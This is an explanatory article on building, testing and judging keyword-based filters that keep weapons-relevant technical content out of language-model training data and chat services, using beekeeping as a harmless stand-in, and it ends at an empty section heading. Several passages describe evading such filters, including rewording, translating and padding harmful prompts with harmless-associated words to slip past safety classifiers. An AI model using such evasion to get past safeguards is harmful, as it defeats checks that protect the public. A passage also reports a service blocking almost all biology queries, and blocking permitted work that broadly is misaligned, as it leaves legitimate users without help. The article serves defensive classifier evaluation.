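# Keyword-based classifiers as filters for dangerous technical content: how to build, test and judge them

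## What keyword-based filters are and where they are used

A keyword-based classifier is a filter that decides whether a text belongs to a forbidden subject based almost entirely on the words it contains. The most familiar examples are the swear-word lists used by internet forums. Developers of language models apply the same idea to technical material, such as weapons-relevant biology and chemistry, mainly to keep it out of training data. Operators of chat services can also use these filters to check users' questions and the model's answers. The filters need little computation and often score very well on their developers' own tests.

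A developer whose keyword-based filter scores 98% on a set of labelled texts can conclude very little without knowing what the 98% is a percentage of and where the texts came from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data shapes a model's behaviour, used a hand-written list of terms designed to catch all 230 labelled examples of the writing the researchers wanted to remove while discarding less than 10% of the training data. Because the list was built to catch those 230 documents, a perfect score on them is almost no evidence of how many similar documents it would miss elsewhere.

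### Types of filter

The simplest keyword-based filter is a blocklist, a fixed list of terms, which flags any text that contains a set number of them. Beekeeping can serve as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden subject. With the terms "hive", "smoker", "brood" and "queen excluder" and a minimum of two matches, the filter flags an instruction to puff the smoker at the hive entrance, but also a sentence about a heavy smoker whose office was a hive of activity. If the program looks for strings of letters instead of whole words, it also counts "archive" and "shiver" as matches for "hive". *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) describes the most studied list of this kind, which Google's researchers used to clean C4, the web corpus behind their T5 model. They set the minimum at a single match.

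A density score divides the number of matches by the length of the text. Two mentions of hives in a 20,000-word almanac therefore count for far less than five in a 60-word note. The weakness of this score is that surrounding text dilutes the matches. If someone pasted the note into the almanac, the combined text would still score very low. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scored documents by density using a list of names connected to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

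A bag-of-words model learns a weight for each word from labelled examples, and adds up the weights of the words it finds:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the number of times the first word of the vocabulary occurs in the text, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Many versions replace the raw counts with TF-IDF values, which favour words that are frequent in one text and rare in the collection. A blocklist that counts every match is the special case where listed words have weight 1 and all others have weight 0. Learned weights can also be negative, so that "cigarette" offsets "smoker", which a plain blocklist cannot do. The model ignores word order, so "The smoke calms the bees, not the keeper" and "the smoke calms the keeper, not the bees" get the same score. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well, as Chen and colleagues did with a tool called fastText, helps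 with phrases like "queen excluder" but not with relations across a sentence.

A language model computes its representation of each word from the words around it, so a classifier built on one represents "smoker" near "hive" differently from "smoker" near "lung". Chen and colleagues tried two main versions of such a classifier. In one, they trained a small language model further on labelled examples. In the other, they gave a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written set of rules and asked it to flag violations. These classifiers are not keyword-based, but they are the alternative an owner would choose, so most judgements about a keyword filter are comparisons with them.

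### Error measures

Say the developer's test set holds 1,000 texts, 100 of them about beekeeping. A table of the filter's verdicts against the true labels, called a confusion matrix, might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping | 98 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Other subjects | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

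Recall is the share of hazardous texts that the filter flags, here 98 of 100, or 98%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hazardous, here 98 of 188, or 52%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the filter classifies correctly, here 90.8%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.68. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so high recall alone does not produce a high F1.

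An owner who reports "98%" from this table has chosen its most flattering number. The gap between recall and precision is realistic. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.02% recall and 58.28% precision for the same blocklist on the same test set. Recall alone is also trivial to raise, since a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

The threshold is the score above which the filter flags a text. Lowering it can only add flagged texts, so recall and the false positive rate can rise but not fall. A reported recall and false positive rate therefore describe the filter at one threshold, and another owner may need a different threshold.

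The base rate is the share of hazardous texts in the stream being filtered. In the table it is 10%, because the developer chose to put 100 beekeeping texts among 1,000. In real streams it is usually much lower. If one text in 1,000 is hazardous and the filter keeps its recall of 98% and its false positive rate of 10%, it flags 98 hazardous texts and 9,990 harmless ones out of 100,000, and precision drops from 52% to about 1%. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because at this base rate a program that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

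### Where the filters run

One use of keyword-based filters is to remove harmful text from training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods for keeping such text out into eight groups. Word lists and other fixed rules appear in the reports on T5, Falcon and Gemma, and classifiers trained to recognise toxic language appear in those on Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of any such method for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that most developers no longer publish their filtering scripts, so it is hard for outsiders to know how much of this filtering still relies on keywords.

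A false positive in training data removes one harmless document from a collection that may hold hundreds of millions, so a single error matters little. Errors do serious damage when they pile up in one field, which tends to happen with hazard filters because harmless science shares its vocabulary with hazardous science. Chen and colleagues saw the main damage from overly aggressive filtering in ordinary chemistry and biology. One way to reduce the damage is to remove smaller pieces of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to harmless abilities.

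A false negative in training data is harder to undo because the model learns from the missed document. Chen and colleagues point out that it can be hard to remove such knowledge afterwards without harming the model's other abilities. A single missed page probably matters little, but missing a whole class of pages, such as every lecture transcript on the subject, could matter a great deal.

Keyword filters are also used in running services, where they check requests, answers or both while a person waits. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes exact-match word filters for prompts and responses. Microsoft lets customers attach a blocklist of terms or regular expressions (patterns that can match several spellings at once) to a deployed model. In China, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the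 State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists keywords among the methods for filtering training data and checking what users type. The standard has been in force since November 2025. An appendix included for reference suggests a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. These keywords cover political and social content, such as incitement and discrimination, not technical hazards.

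In a running service, a false positive immediately turns away someone with a legitimate question, and a false negative immediately gives an answer to someone who should not have it. How an operator weighs the two depends on how bad the worst answer could be. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such choice, though its classifiers are language models, not keyword filters. The company released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests.

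Errors are easier to find and correct when a filter runs on a live service than when it filters training data. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a user whose request triggers the classifier sees a notice that the model has switched, can edit the message and try again, and can report a wrong block. This also helps attackers, who learn from each notice which wording failed and can try again.

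### Distribution shift and obfuscation

A filter can do worse in use than on its test set because of distribution shift or obfuscation, which need different remedies. Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a classifier was built on and those it is used on, without anyone trying to evade it. Obfuscation is when someone deliberately rewords or disguises a text so that a filter misses it.

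The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) gives a simple example of shift. To estimate how much existing training sets for chat models dealt with computer security, the team searched them for 795 English keywords. The search missed relevant prompts in other languages, even though the people who wrote them were not hiding anything. The team then used a language detector to drop non-English prompts from the analysis. This fixed the estimate but would not help a filter that has to work in all languages.

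Distribution shift also affects classifiers much richer than keyword filters. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, and a small trained model scored 0.94. They then filtered real training data and trained new models on what was left. Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced the models' knowledge of the hazardous subjects. When the prompted classifier was added as a second step, that knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in ways the test could not reveal.

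Obfuscation differs from shift because someone is deliberately trying to get past the filter. Forum users have long misspelt swear words to evade word lists, and Anthropic warns of sophisticated actors who make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A filter's owner may not be able to tell obfuscation from shift by reading the text. A beekeeping manual in Polish gets past an English list whether its author is simply Polish or has translated it to escape the filter. Manuals by Polish authors will keep arriving at roughly the same rate, so the owner can collect a sample, measure the miss rate and add Polish terms. Someone evading the filter will respond to the Polish terms by switching to something else. A miss rate estimated under shift therefore holds while the sources stay the same, but the owner can learn little about the next disguise from a miss rate measured on a few chosen ones.

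### Why people keep using them, and why others distrust them

The plainest argument for keyword-based filters is their low cost. Matching against a list was the cheapest method that Chen and colleagues compared, and the fastText model was orders of magnitude cheaper than even their small language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on the synthetic test but was too expensive to run over the whole training collection. A cheap filter can also pass suspicious texts on to a more expensive one.

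Keyword filters are also easy to inspect. When a blocklist flags a page, its operator can print the terms responsible. Before deleting a term such as "smoker" that they think does more harm than good, a reviewer can work out exactly which texts the filter will stop flagging. Nobody can do that with a language model. An operator who has to justify refusals to customers or a regulator may value this more than a few points of F1.

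The argument against keyword-based filters is that words are weak evidence of a text's purpose. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four training-data filters over sentences from the public web: two word lists, a fastText classifier and a small language model. The fastText classifier flagged a description of how to scrape a wart to examine it, which a human annotator wanted to keep as health information. The errors also affect some groups more than others. In the earlier test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men.

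Stranisci and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge 500 sentences, and the annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the error rate on the web at large. It also concerns toxic and sexual language, on which opinions differ more than they would over a laboratory protocol. A bigger model may not solve the problem, because the annotators would also have kept 91.3% of what was flagged by three guardrails, which are language models built to screen requests and answers. Two of the three agreed moderately well with the C4 word list, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

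Filters for technical hazards have to judge purpose as well as context. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A protocol for the vaccine may therefore share most of its vocabulary with a protocol for misuse, and no set of word weights can separate two texts that contain the same words. Language models can use more information than word weights, but Anthropic's classifier still diverted requests in virology and toxicology to a less capable model after the August update.

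## Building the term list or the word weights

A developer can build a keyword filter by choosing terms for a blocklist or by having a program learn a weight for each word. Both methods start from a written definition of the subject and a collection of labelled texts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) describes almost every step of building a blocklist to keep weapons-relevant biology out of training data.

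### Defining the subject and collecting examples

The beekeeping filter's definition of hazardous text might be "directions that would let a beginner open and manage a hive". Honey recipes, bee anatomy and news about dying colonies then count as harmless. If the definition were just "bees", they would all count as hazardous, and the filter would need a much longer term list to catch them.

*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions, says the lack of a clear definition of hazardous information is a major obstacle to building safeguards without blocking useful science. It separates a very small set of topics linked to catastrophic risks from the much wider field of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. It also separates out harmless questions that are close to the boundary.

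Defining the target content broadly can lead to a term list that catches many irrelevant documents. *Alignment Pretraining* aimed to remove writing about misbehaving AI, and included any story of intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. Its hand-written list mainly caught documents about science, software, ecology and military or government matters, few of which are likely to tell such stories.

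Some of the definition of harm has to come from examples. Chen and colleagues suspect that harm is too nuanced to describe fully in a prompt, and that a classifier can learn more of that nuance from labelled documents.

For their positive examples, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of 24,453 papers that accompanies WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam that uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The collection includes papers that the exam's writers used as sources, so a list drawn from it should cover the exam's topics especially well. They took terms from 15,231 of the papers and set others aside for tuning and testing. Nearly all the positives were scientific papers, so the list may lack words that a lecturer or journalist would use.

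The negative examples matter just as much. The word "pollen" distinguishes beekeeping pages well from random web pages but not from gardening guides, so a developer building a beekeeping filter needs gardening guides among the negatives. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's collection of 66,360 general biology papers for this purpose. However, WMDP had already used keywords to exclude papers on the exam's topics from that collection. This keeps hazardous papers out of the negatives, but it probably also removes the harmless papers that are hardest to tell apart from hazardous ones, which can make terms look more distinctive than they are.

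### Extracting and pruning the terms

O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to list the specialised scientific terms in each of the 15,231 papers. They instructed it to include organisms, compounds, diseases, methods and similar terms that would be rare or absent outside scientific writing, and to skip common English words, words used across many sciences and everyday pandemic vocabulary.

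These instructions help prevent false positives on ordinary web pages, but they also exclude the plain words that non-specialists use. Applied to beekeeping, they would keep "queen excluder" and probably drop "hive" and "smoker", so a chatty guide for beginners might contain no listed terms. The instructions also select for technical vocabulary whether or not it relates to weapons.

A second pass dealt with that by having the same model judge whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The model kept any term that matched at least one item on a list of risk topics, which O'Brien and colleagues withheld from publication. This lenient rule favours recall. Judging terms without context takes little compute, but the model has no information about how the papers use them. Given only the word "smoker", it would most likely associate it with tobacco.

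In the third step, O'Brien and colleagues compared how often each term appeared in the positive papers and in the general biology papers. They tried several cut-offs on their tuning set and chose 0.4, but their two explanations of this number are inconsistent. They define the ratio as the percentage of positive papers containing the term, divided by the number of general biology papers containing it. They then say that positive papers make up at least 40% of each remaining term's occurrences.

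Suppose "hive" appears in 60 of 100 beekeeping texts and in 90 of 400 gardening texts. Beekeeping texts are then 60 of the 150 texts that contain the word, or 40%, so the word just passes a 40% cut-off. Dividing the two counts instead gives 60 ÷ 90 = 0.67, and dividing the two percentages gives 60% ÷ 22.5% = 2.7. If the cut-off of 0.4 applies to the ratio of counts, a term can pass when only 29% of the texts containing it are about beekeeping. Anyone who copies the cut-off needs to decide which calculation it applies to.

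Even if the 40% figure is clearly defined, it falls as the base rate falls, just as precision does. With one beekeeping text for every 1,000 gardening texts, it would be about 0.3%.

A higher cut-off removes more of the terms that hazardous and ordinary biology share, which raises precision and lowers recall. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little. In some versions of their system, a second classifier could clear harmless documents that the list had flagged, but no later step could recover a document that the list had missed. The final list has 6,178 terms. A published random sample of 100 of them includes routine laboratory supplies and techniques, which helps explain why the list had high recall and much lower precision.

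### The flagging rule

The list flags any document that contains two or more of its terms. The threshold appears as "more than two" in one sentence of the paper, but as two or more in the other descriptions, including O'Brien and colleagues' blog summary. This rule flagged 8.42% of the about 410 million documents in the main training collection, or roughly 34.5 million.

Requiring a second term removes many accidental matches. In a rough model where harmless pages contain 0.5 listed terms on average and matches occur independently, about 39% of these pages contain at least one term, but only 9% contain two or more. However, the filter then misses short hazardous texts that contain only one listed term.

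A fixed minimum works less well for long documents. If the harmless page were four times as long, it would contain two listed terms on average, and the chance of flagging it would rise from 9% to 59%. A density score corrects for length but brings back the problem of the note pasted into the almanac.

The developer also has to decide whether different forms of a name, or repeated mentions of one term, count as separate terms. If the list contains both "colony collapse disorder" and its abbreviation "CCD", a news story reaches the minimum just by giving the full name followed by the abbreviation. Grouping the forms of each name and counting each group once avoids both problems, but someone has to build the groups.

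O'Brien and colleagues read a few documents that their filters had removed. Non-technical articles about the social and economic effects of COVID-19 were common false positives, although the researchers had instructed the model in the extraction prompt to skip everyday pandemic words. Most of the flagged posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also looked harmless.

### Learning the weights

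For the beekeeping filter, a bag-of-words model might learn these weights:

score = −3 + 1.5 × (hive) + 2.0 × (queen cell) + 1.0 × (smoker)

Each name in brackets stands for the number of times the term occurs, and every other word has a weight of 0. A queen cell is the wax chamber in which a colony raises a new queen. The sentence "Light the smoker, open the hive and cut out the queen cell" contains each term once, so its score is −3 + 1.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 1.5. The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

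p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

For a score of 1.5, this gives a probability of 0.82. Without the queen cell, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first version and pass the second.

**Naive Bayes** gets its weights by counting. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, estimate the probability of a word in each class of texts as

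P(word | class) = (count of the word in the class + 1) ÷ (all words in the class + V)

where V is the number of different words in the whole training set. With two classes, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, also known as its log-odds weight:

weight = log [P(word | beekeeping) ÷ P(word | harmless)]

If the beekeeping texts and the harmless texts contain the same total number of words, the denominators cancel. The counts below then produce the weights in the example.

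| Term | Count in beekeeping texts | Count in harmless texts | Ratio after adding 1 to each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hive | 89 | 19 | 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 | 1.5 |
| queen cell | 36 | 4 | 37 ÷ 5 = 7.4 | 2.0 |
| smoker | 18 | 6 | 19 ÷ 7 = 2.7 | 1.0 |

The constant is the logarithm of the odds that a text is about beekeeping, before the filter processes any of its words. A constant of −3 means about one beekeeping text for every 20 harmless ones. Naive Bayes normally takes these odds from the training set, but a developer who knows that the real stream has a different base rate can use that instead.

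Adding 1 to each count prevents extreme weights for rare words. Suppose "propolis", a resin that bees collect, appears three times in the beekeeping texts and never in the harmless ones. Without the correction, its weight would be infinite, and one mention would flag a text regardless of its other words. Adding 1 to both counts reduces the weight to log 4, or about 1.4.

The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class. But a text that mentions a queen cell is also more likely to mention brood, frames and drones. Naive Bayes counts each of these words as separate evidence, so its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

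**Logistic regression** uses the same kind of score but fits all the weights together. It looks for the constant and the weights that minimise

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log (1 − p)] + λ Σ w²

The first sum runs over the training texts, with y = 1 for a beekeeping text and y = 0 for a harmless one. In the simplest fitting method, each text shifts the weights of the words it contains in proportion to y − p, where p is the model's probability that the text is about beekeeping. If p is 0.82 for a harmless novel, the novel lowers the weights of "hive", "smoker" and its other words in proportion to 0.82. A real manual with the same probability raises the weights of its words in proportion to only 0.18, because the model was already nearly right about it. Two words that always occur together end up sharing the weight that Naive Bayes would give to each in full.

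The second sum penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty stops the model from relying heavily on a word that appears in only a few training texts. It also lowers the weights of rare technical names that are good evidence. Jurafsky and Martin note that methods like logistic regression are often more accurate than Naive Bayes and more widely used.

**TF-IDF** changes the numbers that go into the sum. Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, used a common version of it to group 33,412 reports of computer security incidents by theme:

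idf = log [(1 + N) ÷ (1 + df)] + 1

tf = 1 + log (count)

N is the number of texts in the collection, and df is the number that contain the term. The term's value is tf × idf. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a term found in 49 has an idf of 4.0, while "the", found in all of them, has an idf of 1. Ten mentions of a term count 3.3 times as much as one, so each repeat adds less than the one before. Corona-Fraga and colleagues then scaled each text's values so that their squares added up to 1, which stops long texts from scoring highly just because they are long.

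They also dropped every term that appeared in fewer than 20 reports. This cutoff makes sense for finding broad themes, but in a hazard filter it could delete a specialised name that appears in only a dozen papers, all of them hazardous.

**fastText**, one of the tools that Chen and colleagues tried, gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a vector, which is a short list of numbers adjusted during training. It averages the vectors v₁ to vₙ in a text and multiplies the average by a vector of weights u:

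score = b + u · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n

Each word or word pair contributes u · v ÷ n, so fastText still adds up one fixed value per item, despite its extra numbers. Word pairs are difficult to use because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs, and the training texts will contain few examples of most of them.

*A Bulletproof Business?* (Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric, 2026) compared a keyword list with logistic regression on TF-IDF values for recognising Telegram advertisements for criminal web hosting and similar services. The team had 261 labelled messages and tested on a quarter of them, about 65.

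| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 over all labels | F1 averaged over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 74.6% | 97.9% | 0.847 | 0.759 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 88.0% | 91.7% | 0.898 | 0.716 |

Ricaldi and colleagues chose the learned weights because they produced fewer false alarms than the list. The list did better when every category counted equally, perhaps because a person can write down the right word for a rare service after seeing one or two advertisements, while logistic regression needs more examples. But the list's measured recall is probably too high. Ricaldi and colleagues had used category keywords to select 250 of the 261 test messages, so advertisements without such words had little chance of being included.

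### What a sum of word weights leaves out

Neither pruning nor better fitting can fix errors that come from adding up words. The table applies the beekeeping formula to five short texts.

| Text | Kind of text | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light the smoker, open the hive and cut out the queen cell. | Instruction | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Never light a smoker, open a hive or touch a queen cell without training. | Warning | 1.5 | 0.82 |
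| The museum has an antique smoker, a glass hive and a wax model of a queen cell. | Museum notice | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| The smoker in the corner called the prison a hive and her own room the queen cell. | Fiction | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Puff smoke under the lid, wait a minute, then lift the frames out one by one. | Instruction | −3 | 0.05 |

Negation is a problem because a warning such as "never open the hive" contains the same key words as an instruction to open it. Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple remedy used in analysing film reviews. The program marks every word between a "not" or "never" and the next punctuation mark, so "hive" in the warning becomes NOT_hive, a new word with its own weight. This works quite well for opinions, since "not good" is roughly the opposite of "good". It works less well for instructions, because "never open the hive in the rain" is still advice on how to open a hive.

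The museum notice and the manual name the same objects for different purposes. A model with more weights could learn to treat "museum" and "antique" as signs of a harmless text and subtract points for them. It would subtract the same amount wherever the words appear, so a manual with a chapter on antique equipment would also score lower.

The score does not measure the level of detail either. Adding ten more steps in plain words to the first text would make it far more useful to a beginner without changing its score. The last text scores no higher than an empty text, although it is already a usable instruction.

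In the fictional sentence, "smoker" means a person. Word pairs such as "heavy smoker" can sometimes separate the two senses, but the result depends on small choices in how the text is prepared. Some developers delete very common words such as "the" before counting, which turns "light the smoker", an instruction, into "light smoker", a person who smokes little. Jurafsky and Martin say that deleting such words does not improve performance in most applications.

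### Many names for one thing

Technical subjects are especially hard for word lists because one thing can have many names. Customs officers face this problem when they compare export declarations with lists of controlled chemicals. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2020), in *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents*, point out that a chemical may be controlled even if the name on the declaration is not on the list, because the list may use a synonym.

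Registry numbers, which identify substances in a standard catalogue, solve only part of the problem because slightly different forms of a molecule have different numbers. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, have similarly recommended that registry numbers alone should not define which chemicals the treaty's lists cover (OPCW, 2019).

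Some entries on these lists cover whole families of chemicals, including members that nobody has made yet. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) contains up to 35,849 substances, but according to its introduction, these families make a complete database impossible. A blocklist that copied every name in it would still be incomplete.

Costanzi and colleagues proposed comparing molecular structures instead of names. American University has since released a free tool, developed by Costanzi, that translates a name or other identifier into a structure and checks it against the controlled chemicals and families. Different names for the same substance can then lead to the same result.

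This approach is harder to apply to ordinary documents. An earlier prototype, described in the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023), could not pick out the relevant details on a customs form by itself, and its testers had to look up some names in other databases. A filter for training data would have to find chemical names in millions of pages of prose. Laboratory methods and equipment have no molecular structure to compare, so the developer has to collect their synonyms some other way.

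Corona-Fraga and colleagues dealt with one kind of synonym by expanding abbreviations with a dictionary of 1,124 entries before counting words. Such a dictionary introduces new ambiguities. Queen breeders may write "AI" for artificial insemination, but a filter that expands every "AI" this way will wrongly detect queen breeding in articles about software. Each added synonym can raise recall but can also bring in harmless texts that use the word in another sense.

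New names cause misses even if the list was complete when it was made. Ricaldi and colleagues mention fast-changing, community-specific vocabulary as a persistent obstacle in research on online crime. A blocklist cannot match a term that nobody has added, and Naive Bayes ignores words that were not in its training texts. A learned model may still flag the text because of the familiar words around the new name, but those words often appear in ordinary scientific writing too.

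Removing the vocabulary that hazardous and harmless science share leaves mostly specialised names. Costanzi and colleagues note that more complex molecules have more valid names. A list pruned for precision may therefore depend on the terms whose synonyms are hardest to collect, a problem that a developer may not notice at first.

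## Finding out what the classifier has learned

Suppose every beekeeping text in a training set is an instruction, such as "Light the smoker", and every harmless text is a question, such as "What do bees eat?" A bag-of-words model can separate the two groups perfectly by giving large negative weights to "what" and the question mark. It will do equally well on held-out texts from the same collection, because they follow the same pattern. In use, it may flag "Light the candles" and pass "What is the best way to open a hive?"

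The question mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no stable link to what the filter should detect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists several other names for the problem, including "Clever Hans behavior", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by its questioner.

More complex classifiers also use shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts and traced their effect inside language models. Certain components responded to the names and pushed the model towards a decision before it had processed the whole review.

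A developer can look for shortcuts by reading the largest weights, then testing contrast pairs, and then testing harmless texts full of alarming words.

### Reading the largest weights

The developer of a keyword-based model can print the terms with the 50 largest positive and 50 largest negative weights and check whether each one relates to beekeeping. "Hive" and "queen cell" clearly do, but "step" and "your" reflect a style of writing. The name of a beekeeping club may only indicate which dataset a text came from. Leave-one-dataset-out tests can detect this problem.

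The largest weights often belong to rare words, so a common shortcut can sit much further down the list. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked words by local mutual information (LMI) instead:

LMI(word, label) = P(word, label) × log [P(label | word) ÷ P(label)]

The first factor measures how often the word and the label occur together, and the logarithm measures how much more likely the label becomes when the word is present. The table compares LMI with Naive Bayes weights for 500 beekeeping texts and 500 harmless ones, under the assumption that a word appears at most once per text and that both groups have the same total length.

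| Word | Beekeeping texts | Harmless texts | Naive Bayes weight | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| propolis | 5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.003 |
| your | 400 | 200 | 0.7 | 0.115 |

"Propolis" has the larger weight, but "your" affects 600 texts and has an LMI about 33 times as high. A developer who reads only the top of the weight list could miss "your". A word with a small weight can still matter, because logistic regression divides weight among words that tend to occur together.

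Tasawong and colleagues applied LMI to the training data of WildGuard, a language model built to screen prompts. The five entries most strongly associated with harmless prompts were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmless prompts in that data were often questions, while harmful ones tended to be commands.

A language model has no list of word weights to read, so Tasawong and colleagues tested the effect of these words directly. They took the 100 words most associated with harmful prompts and joined between 1 and 100 of them at random. The strings had no meaning, so the team counted every flag as an error. WildGuard and another safeguard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more strings as the number of words grew, and flagged them more often than strings of random words. This is good evidence that the words influence the classification, although flagging a meaningless string of alarming words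 is not a serious mistake.

The team also added words associated with harmless prompts to 683 harmful ones. The number that each safeguard wrongly accepted rose gradually, to 20 for WildGuard and 135 for NemoGuard. NemoGuard's recall on the same benchmark was 94.2%, so it probably missed about 40 without the added words. WildGuard still caught about 97%, which suggests that the words had only a small influence on it.

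### Testing contrast pairs

A contrast pair consists of two texts that share most of their vocabulary but need different verdicts. "How do I calm a hive with a smoker?" is about beekeeping, while "How do I calm a smoker with hives?" is about a rash. If the model treats "hive" and "hives" as one word, the beekeeping formula gives both questions the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an openly released prompt classifier, traces the method to two 2020 studies on general language tasks. In one, Kaushik and colleagues edited documents just enough to reverse their correct labels. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited documents failed on the other set. The HaloGuard team wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory in its safety rules, using settings such as teaching, journalism and medicine. A tester can likewise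 cover every subcategory, since a few pairs about the most obvious terms would leave most of the subject unchecked.

The results need to be scored by pair, because a filter that gives both texts in every pair the same verdict classifies half the texts correctly, which may look like partial success, without getting any pair right.

XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, uses the same idea. It includes "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, alongside a question about killing a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses XSTest to compare word-based classifiers with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text.

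Tsatsos measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Each test used a group of prompts the classifiers had not been trained on.

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF values of single words | 0.679 | – |
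| The same with sequences of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probes on four language models | 0.878–0.931 | 0.669–0.840 |

The word-based classifiers still beat chance on XSTest because the prompts in each pair share their alarming words but differ in others, such as "process" and "person". The probes clearly used more than the words. Their advantage over the word-based classifiers was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate collection whose harmless prompts also sound dangerous, and it almost disappeared for one of the four models. A developer who had tested only on XSTest would have been too confident that the probes could tell harm from alarming language.

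Another way to test whether a classifier relies on particular words is to delete them and score the texts again. In *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), deleting highly predictive words reduced the AUC of probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means that harmful prompts usually scored lower than harmless ones. If the deletion had only removed evidence, the AUC would have fallen to about 0.5, the level of chance. Deleting the same number of random words would provide a useful comparison.

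### Testing harmless texts full of alarming words

One check measures how often the words with the largest weights in the filter cause false alarms. The developer puts these words into ordinary, harmless texts, such as crossword clues, spelling questions and translations, so every flag is a false positive.

He, Sel and colleagues built such a test for hazardous biology in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026). They combined about 64 biology keywords with 12 neutral contexts and had a language model write a prompt for each combination. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only the 448 prompts rated 1, the score for prompts that no reasonable person would find suspicious.

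All the probes that He and colleagues tested did worse on these prompts than on their main test sets, and a language model they had trained further as a classifier showed a comparable drop. The training data already included many harmless texts about biology, so the team partly blames how the probes combine evidence. In many of them, a few high-scoring words can decide the verdict for a whole conversation. The team's own probe needs several passages to support a verdict, but it still did poorly on long expert discussions full of technical terms. It also flagged players who asked for tips on a video game about spreading a disease.

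The result of running this test on a blocklist depends on how many matches the list requires before it flags a text. If each prompt contains one listed term, a list that requires one match will flag every prompt, and a list that requires two will flag none. Neither result is much evidence of how the list handles real texts. The test also needs harmless texts that contain several listed terms, as a genuine crossword or glossary might.

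### Wang and colleagues' experiments

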